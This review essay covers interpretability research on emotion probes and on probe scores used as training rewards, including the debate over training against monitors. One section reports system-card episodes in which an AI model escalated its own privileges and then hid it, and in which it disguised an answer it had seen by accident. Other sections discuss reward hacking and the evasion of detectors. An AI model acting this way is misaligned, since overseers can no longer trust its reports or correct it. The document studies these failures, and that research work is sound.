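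### A test without emotion words

A simpler explanation than either is that emotion readings respond mainly to emotional vocabulary. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests this on six versions of Llama and Gemma with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a photograph. Each emotion appears in three subjects, so grief can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 scenes cover the same subjects without emotional content.

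Probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones with an AUROC of essentially 1 in all six models. To check that the probes were not just detecting vivid writing, Keeman used them to score another 24 neutral scenes with as much sensory detail as the emotional ones. These scenes averaged 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

Identifying which emotion a scene conveyed was harder. The AUROC for eight emotions was at least 0.999 when the text contained emotion words. Without them, it ranged from 0.933 in the smallest instruction-trained model to 0.989 in the largest base model. Probes trained on text with emotion words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on scenes without them. A monitor built from text with emotion words would therefore lose some accuracy on users who describe their distress only indirectly.

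Keeman concludes that models detect emotional significance by one mechanism and sort emotions by another. Part of the evidence comes from copying activations from one text to another. This counted as a success in all 17 pairs of texts about different emotions and in seven of the eight pairs about the same emotion. Keeman infers that the copied activations carry a general signal of emotional importance. But a single failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would fall in the group of eight about a third of the time, so the difference between the groups is very weak evidence.

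The result rules out the idea that probes can detect only emotional words. Keeman's claim that every earlier study relied on such words is too strong. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* also describes using input texts without them, though to study how models express emotions. Keeman also wrote all the scenes alone, without a panel to confirm that readers see the intended emotions.

A more important limit for Peiris's question is that the scenes convey emotion entirely through situations. A probe that recognizes bereavement and one that recognizes grief would both respond to the urn on the kitchen table. The three subject areas per emotion were meant to help distinguish the two. If a model represents grief as such, it should represent scenes of grief similarly whether they concern a death or a career. None of 48 statistical tests of this was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only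 four scenes in each combination of emotion and subject, the tests had at most a 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the results are weak evidence either way. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) introduces a larger set of scenes intended to make such comparisons possible.

Khan and colleagues compared how well emotion vectors predict sentiment with how much models rely on them. In two small Qwen models, a probe given only a tweet's scores on eight emotion vectors classified it as positive or negative with 89% to 91% accuracy. They then removed the emotional component from the activations and had the models classify the tweets themselves. For comparison, they removed random components, scaling the emotional removal so that both changed the activations by about the same amount. Removing the emotional component lowered accuracy more than removing random components did, by 2.4 percentage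 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On movie reviews, the differences were about 0.6 points and not significant. The vectors therefore carried a lot of information about sentiment, but the models depended on them only slightly more than on random directions. That small difference may reflect sentiment in general, and Khan and colleagues do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

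### The comparison on concealment episodes

Peiris proposes using two episodes from the Mythos Preview system card to distinguish between the two explanations. In both, early versions of the model covered up what they had done. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and wrote the code to disable itself afterward. In the second, the model accidentally came across an answer in a search after being told not to look it up. It submitted the answer without disclosing that it had seen it, and widened the stated margin of error to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight".

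Anthropic analyzed both episodes with sparse autoencoder features and verbal descriptions of the model's activations. Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. In the first episode, the language of the descriptions grew more excited as the model worked out its exploit, then switched to phrases such as "cleanup to avoid detection". The card does not report emotion vectors for either episode.

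Peiris suggests computing the emotion vectors for the first episode. If the model has functional emotions that drive its behavior, the vectors should show a recognizable pattern throughout the episode. If they only reflect part of the situation, they might respond during the excited phase but not during the concealment, while the features for concealment stay active. A second test would compare timing in the programming tasks. If features for cheating become active before or at the same time as the "desperate" vector, desperation is more likely to be a by-product of the situation than the cause of the cheating.

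The card reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to a feature for "unsafe and risky code" are all negative and intense. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of it (0.13 squared is about 0.017). Peiris asks for the same figures for the concealment features. This further test needs only a calculation, and it would put an upper limit on how much of those features an emotion monitor could detect.

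The comparison would be informative, but probably less decisive than Peiris hopes. With 171 vectors and a one-in-twenty threshold, about nine would appear to respond by chance, so the researchers would have to specify beforehand which emotions should be active. Even if the "nervous" or "guilty" vectors responded, the situational explanation could still be right, because people describe cover-ups in those terms. Flat readings would be more useful because they would show that an emotion monitor can miss concealment. However, two episodes are too few to estimate how often this happens, and flat readings would leave open whether desperation causes cheating elsewhere.

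It is unclear whether anyone has published this comparison. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 applies emotion probes to interviews about the model's circumstances, but those interviews are not episodes of concealment. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes a broader search for differences between a model's internal states and what it writes. That analysis used natural language autoencoders and did not compare them with emotion vectors.

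### What depends on the answer

Under either explanation, a developer can use the vectors as an alarm where someone has checked that they predict trouble. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a broken tool returned no output through 847 attempts, and the "desperate" vector gradually became more active as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. Whether the vector represents desperation or a lack of options, a high reading is a good reason to look at the transcript. Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed training tasks.

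The explanations lead to different predictions about cases that nobody has checked. Anthropic suggests that emotion vectors could make better monitors than a list of specific bad behaviors, because desperation can arise in many situations. If the vectors represent functional emotions, this is a reasonable hope. If Peiris is right, a monitor will work where the dangerous situation resembles one that people describe in emotional terms, and may fail where it does not, as in calm and competent concealment. Under either explanation, the results on destructive actions are a warning against monitoring only for desperation or panic, because the increased activity there came from positive emotions.

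The two interpretations also suggest different changes to training. Anthropic proposes teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation, strengthening representations of calm, and including more examples of healthy emotional regulation in the text that models first learn from. If Peiris's hypothesis is right, a calmer model might still cheat when it runs out of options. The developer would have to change that response, for example by training the model on impossible tasks where the correct answer is to report that they are impossible.

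Calm may have opposite effects on different behaviors. Steering with the "calm" vector reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. These were different models, tasks and vectors, so the results do not strictly conflict. But if a developer trained a model to be calmer because calm sounds safe, and then measured only cheating, they could miss an increase in destructive actions such as deleting files.

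## Using a probe score as a training reward

Using a probe to flag errors doesn't change the model. A developer who wants the model to make fewer errors can use probe scores as rewards in training. The results so far conflict. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model collapsed when they rewarded it with an almost perfect probe for correct arithmetic, whereas Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire report a system with 58% fewer hallucinations. How strongly the second result supports probe rewards depends on what the system included.

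### How the Goodfire experiment worked

Reinforcement learning can require millions of rewards, and checking a factual claim takes a web search. The Goodfire team therefore ran a large set of searches once, trained probes to predict the results, and used the probes' scores as rewards during training. They worked with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

To collect labels, they first had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and people's lives. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims in these answers and looked each one up twice. It labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported. The rest were unclear or got different verdicts in the two checks.

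Gemma then had to keep, correct or retract each unsupported claim. Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful, compared with 69% of the retractions, probably because it is easier to express doubt about a date than to supply the right one.

The team used these labels to train four probes. One finds the claims in a text, and another estimates whether a claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers. The other two predict Gemini's grades, one for corrections and one for retractions. All four are more elaborate than a linear probe because they also learn which tokens to weight most.

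During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each answer that the model in training writes. If the error probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, the model in training writes 32 responses to that claim. The frozen copy processes these too, and the probe for corrections or retractions turns the copy's activations into a reward. Because the copy's weights never change, the probe's score depends only on the text. The team gave no reward to responses that the original Gemma rated too vague, and capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 so that the model would not retract everything.

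The AUROC of 0.94 therefore measures the performance of the alarm, which selects the claims that the model has to reconsider. The rewards came from the two probes that grade responses. No probe directly rewarded the model for making fewer errors in the first place.

Running the reward probes for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800 (12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each). Using Gemini instead to grade the 32,768 responses in each update would have cost about $344,000 at $35 per 1,000 searches, or 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the labels used to train the probes. Checking the claims and grading the responses for those labels would have cost around $60,000 at the same price. The saving is still large, and later training runs could reuse the labels.

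### Where the 58% came from

The team tested the trained model on 999 new questions with the alarm still running. Whenever the alarm flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 responses and the probes helped choose one. The chosen response went into the answer, and the model continued from there. Gemini then counted the unsupported claims.

| | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
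|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same, after crediting successful responses | 7.4 | a further 13% |

Only the first 10 points are an improvement in the model's ordinary writing. The next 35 points come from the effect of inserted responses on the text that follows. For example, a model that has just corrected a birthplace will not invent a childhood there, and it may also become more careful in general. Part of this effect comes from making fewer claims, about 59 in answers with insertions instead of 64. The last 13 points are errors that a response corrected or withdrew, minus true claims that the model wrongly took back.

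Much of the benefit does not require training. With the same alarm and insertions, the original Gemma already had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it wrote one response to each flagged claim. The trained model, also writing one response per claim, had about 57% fewer, so training added roughly 25 percentage points.

The team also tried fine-tuning on the graded responses without reinforcement learning. This reached 39% with insertions and left the model's own writing no more accurate, though the team evaluated only one run. In an earlier version of the project, they had used Gemma's written ratings of its responses as the reward, and the model hallucinated more. Gemma's activations seem to contain information about response quality that its written ratings lack. When the team chose among 256 responses from the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more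 often than choices based on Gemma's ratings.

### Side effects and the choice of grader

Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the trained model had reduced its errors by becoming vague or had lost other abilities. Without insertions, it made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6). Nine of ten standard benchmark scores moved by at most one point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers and rated the trained model's higher in 508.

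The alarm also worked about as well after training, catching about 61% of the trained model's errors compared with 62% of the original model's. The reward probes chose equally good responses whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. In their plain-language account, Prasad and colleagues conclude that, at least in this setup, "changing behavior turns out to be far easier than changing representations".

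As a side effect, insertions derailed the text in about 3% of answers. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail, wrote that it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

After training, Gemma also almost never defended true claims, whereas before training it had stood by them after 29% to 44% of false alarms. As a result, an average answer lost about one true claim. The 58% figure already includes these losses as errors. The likely cause is that standing by a claim received no reward, even when the claim was true. The reward probes could not have corrected this, because they were trained only on responses to unsupported claims.

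A more serious problem is that Gemini labelled the claims, graded the responses that the reward probes learned from, and then judged the trained model. This resembles criterion contamination. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake, training will reward it, and the final evaluation will count it as progress. Web searches should limit such mistakes but cannot rule them out. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the system makes fewer claims that Gemini rejects, but somewhat weaker evidence that it makes fewer false claims.

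The team acknowledges that its labels are consistent partly because of how they were constructed, and it audited them by hand. Team members repeated the web searches themselves for more than 500 randomly chosen examples and checked whether each label and its stated reason fitted the context. They do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. That figure would have been useful, since a sample of that size would have estimated an agreement rate near 85% to within about 3 percentage points. It would also help if people or a different model judged a few hundred claims from the original and trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

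### Toxicity, and some null results

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested probe-based training on a smaller scale. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma that had received no safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. The researchers used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they repeated this with an ordinary text classifier in place of the probe, and with the average of ten probes.

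The original model gave a toxic reply to 23 of 100 test comments. The tests after training also included probes that had not been used during training and new probes trained on the finished model's activations.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies out of 100 | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
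| Ten probes | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Toxicity fell in all three cases, and it remained easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences creates an incentive for the model to keep the relevant information. But they ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. They also did all the probe scoring before training began, so the experiment involved one round of selection and was a mild test of how optimization affects a probe.

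Their other experiment used the probe's score as a penalty while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Toxic replies rose from 22 to 38 out of 100 without the penalty and to 35 with it. The difference of three replies could easily be due to chance, so this is close to a null result.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies. They rewarded it for accuracy and quality, but also for the number of facts, so the model could gain by inventing some. Penalizing answers that a probe flagged did not reduce the inventing. After several changes to the setup, invented biographies became only 9 percentage points less common. With similar improvements, using a capable language model as a judge reduced them by 86 points. In a medical chat task, however, the improved probe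 setup did about as well as the judge, reducing how often the model agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis by 22 points, against 23 for the judge.

A monitor's accuracy or AUROC before training was a poor guide to these outcomes. In a third task, programming, four judge models were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones were more robust during it. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and purely random errors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

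Probes helped Goodfire with hallucinations but did little for Wong and colleagues, and several differences could explain this. Goodfire's probes ran on a frozen copy of the model and were trained on Gemma's own answers to the same kind of question, while the biography probe ran on the model being trained and was itself trained on other data. The biography reward also favored inventing facts, which Goodfire's did not, and the models differed in size. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

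Other researchers have built similar rewards. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, with a penalty for hallucination risk computed from a model's internal attention patterns. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) proposes using an internal direction associated with shortcuts to reduce cheating on programming tasks.

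### The dispute over training on internals

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not use probe scores as training rewards at all. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training against the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique", and critics have applied the phrase to Goodfire's work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a coauthor of the biography study, defended research on the subject in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026).

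Nanda mainly argues that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior. Developers already accept this for a model's outputs, although outputs are an imperfect proxy too. By convention they avoid it for written reasoning, and they mostly ignore activations. He sees no principled reason to treat activations differently from outputs, so the question is how well each kind of training works and what it damages. He adds that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals. For example, a developer may want a model to behave well for the right reasons, and not because it has noticed it is being tested.

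The critics reply that a model's internals are especially valuable as a held-out detector. A developer who trains on outputs can check the model's written reasoning for problems, and one who distrusts the reasoning can check the activations. A developer who trains on the activations may have nothing left to check. Training can teach a model to satisfy a detector without changing the behavior the detector was meant to catch. So a low score after training is not evidence of success, as *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) argues.

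This objection is about how many independent checks remain, so it is compatible with everything being a proxy, and it would hold even if probes were better rewards than human preferences. Its weak point is the assumption that a model's internals already provide a useful check. Nanda writes that "we don't have lie detectors that I trust", and lie detectors have done poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Giving up a training method to protect a detector makes sense only if the detector works, or probably will.

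The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. In the discussion under Nanda's essay, one critic expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to cure reward hacking unless someone first shows that it damages detection, and thinks the burden should be reversed. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily show such damage. He also doubts that companies will adopt the method soon, because it would complicate their training systems, but another commenter estimates that the change would take a few days.

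### Reward models as probes

One reply in that discussion is that companies have for years trained against reward models, which are similar to probes. A typical reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, just as a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations it reads. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) builds a reward model from five linear probes on the activations of a model that stays fixed while the probes learn, which removes most of the remaining difference. If training against reward models has not ruined interpretability, training against probes may not either.

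The comparison with a reward model fits Goodfire's experiment well. A probe on a frozen copy reads finished text and returns a score, as a reward model does, and the score never depends on the activations of the model being trained. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) gives this independence as the reason for reading a frozen model when rewarding a system that writes practice problems. The critics worry most about probes that read the model being trained, so their argument is much weaker against Goodfire's method than against the biography probe. For the same reason, Goodfire's success is only limited evidence about training a model with a probe that reads its own activations.

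*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares penalties computed from a frozen copy of the model with penalties computed from the model's own activations. The researchers penalized an internal direction associated with cheating on a number puzzle. Both methods almost eliminated cheating, but the model solved 71% of puzzles honestly with the frozen copy and 48% to 60% with its own activations. In this case, using the frozen copy protected the signal and also produced a better model.

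### Frozen and retrained probes

A developer can also freeze the probe or retrain it as the model trains. Nanda was more worried about regular retraining, say every 100 updates. After training against a fixed probe, one can probably still fit a new probe to the finished model. Repeated retraining pushes the model away from being readable by any probe, and could eventually make it unreadable to all of them. He also guessed that retraining would, unfortunately, make the method more effective. A commenter objected that having to refit a probe once doesn't suggest that refitting will fail later.

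Researchers tested this later in the year in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be less harmful or more honest, and the only signal for better behavior was the score from probes on the model being trained. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed, they soon stopped detecting harm, but a separate judge still scored the models' answers above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, about the level expected from a failed intervention. When the researchers updated the probes after every step, harmfulness fell substantially. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

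Nanda's guess about effectiveness was therefore right in this case, but the damage he feared did not appear. New linear probes on the finished models detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the originals.

These figures come from labelled examples like those used to train the probes. They show that the finished models' activations still distinguish honest from dishonest text of that kind. An auditor would care more about the lies that the finished model still tells, and those may be harder to detect than the ones training removed. Longer training could also have a different effect. The study is good evidence against a blanket rule, but it does not settle how much retraining is possible before a detector stops working.

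### Whether other detectors survive

If training makes one detector unreliable, others may still work. Nanda points out that interpretability has many techniques, so a different kind of probe, or a tool that describes activations in words, might succeed where a linear probe fails. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* builds on this idea by proposing one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, but a company can run a slow, thorough examination once before release. The essay concedes that simple ways of training against a probe make it useless, and that tools that share assumptions about how models store information may fail together.

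Some evidence supports that last concern. In the programming task, Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43 points in the runs they examined. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same outputs. The judges read text, not activations, so the result may not carry over to probes. But it shows that keeping a detector out of training does not make it independent. All four judges were language models with the same instructions, so Campbell and Fiske would have called them a single method.

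The held-out probes in the toxicity study have the same limitation. They differed from the probes used in training only in the comments they were trained on. A more convincing held-out detector would use a different method and different labels. Developers would also need to test the detector after training the model, using cases whose answers they know by other means, because accuracy measured on the original model would be out of date.

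### Whether the meaning of the score mattered

Most decisions in the Goodfire experiment would have been the same whether the scores reflect the model's belief, the strength of a recalled association or Gemini's likely verdict. The frozen copy, the cap on retractions and the checks for vagueness all address the general risk that a model will exploit its reward, and the team could judge them by their results.

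The interpretation matters more for the errors the alarm misses, which with insertions were 44% of the unsupported claims. If Cheang and colleagues are right about recall, the system will tend to withdraw hesitant errors and leave confident ones, which readers are more likely to believe. A developer concerned about this would sort the missed errors by how well known their subjects are, collect more labels where the alarm does badly, and wait for the results before advertising the model as more truthful.

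Other problems called for a better understanding of the labels rather than the activations. The reward probes were trained only on responses to unsupported claims, and anyone who noticed this could have predicted that the model would give in to false alarms. Including true claims among the examples, and rewarding the model for defending them, might have prevented this. Something similar happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The probes had learned to separate harmful text from harmless text, so the signal did not favor a clear refusal over other harmless text. When a user asked how to make a bomb, one trained model offered a recipe for chicken fajitas. A developer who wanted refusals would have needed a different signal, and could have discovered this by reading a few answers.

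For the toxicity experiments, it is hard to name a decision that would have changed, because anyone can tell whether a reply is toxic by reading it. The case is similar for the failed biography probe, which caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent facts. Testing the probe on biographies from partway through a training run would have revealed this weakness without any theory of what the probe measured.

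Knowing what a score measures matters most when the developer's decision is about a named trait. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another paper from Goodfire, describe how to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait that happens to go with high rewards. One method subtracts a score for the trait from the reward:

$$r'=r-\lambda s$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $s$ is the trait's score from a probe or similar feature, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. If an overconfident answer earns a reward of 3 and has a trait score of 2, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces its reward to 2. The researchers altered 5% of a model's training data to teach it traits such as overconfidence and formality, and found that this correction substantially reduced the traits.

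In that test, the researchers knew which traits they had planted. With ordinary data, a developer has to decide from a feature's label whether to subtract it. If a feature labelled "overconfidence" also responds to any plain, direct answer, subtracting it will teach the model to hedge about things it knows. The overconfidence measure would still improve, so the developer would have to check separately whether the model still answers easy questions directly.
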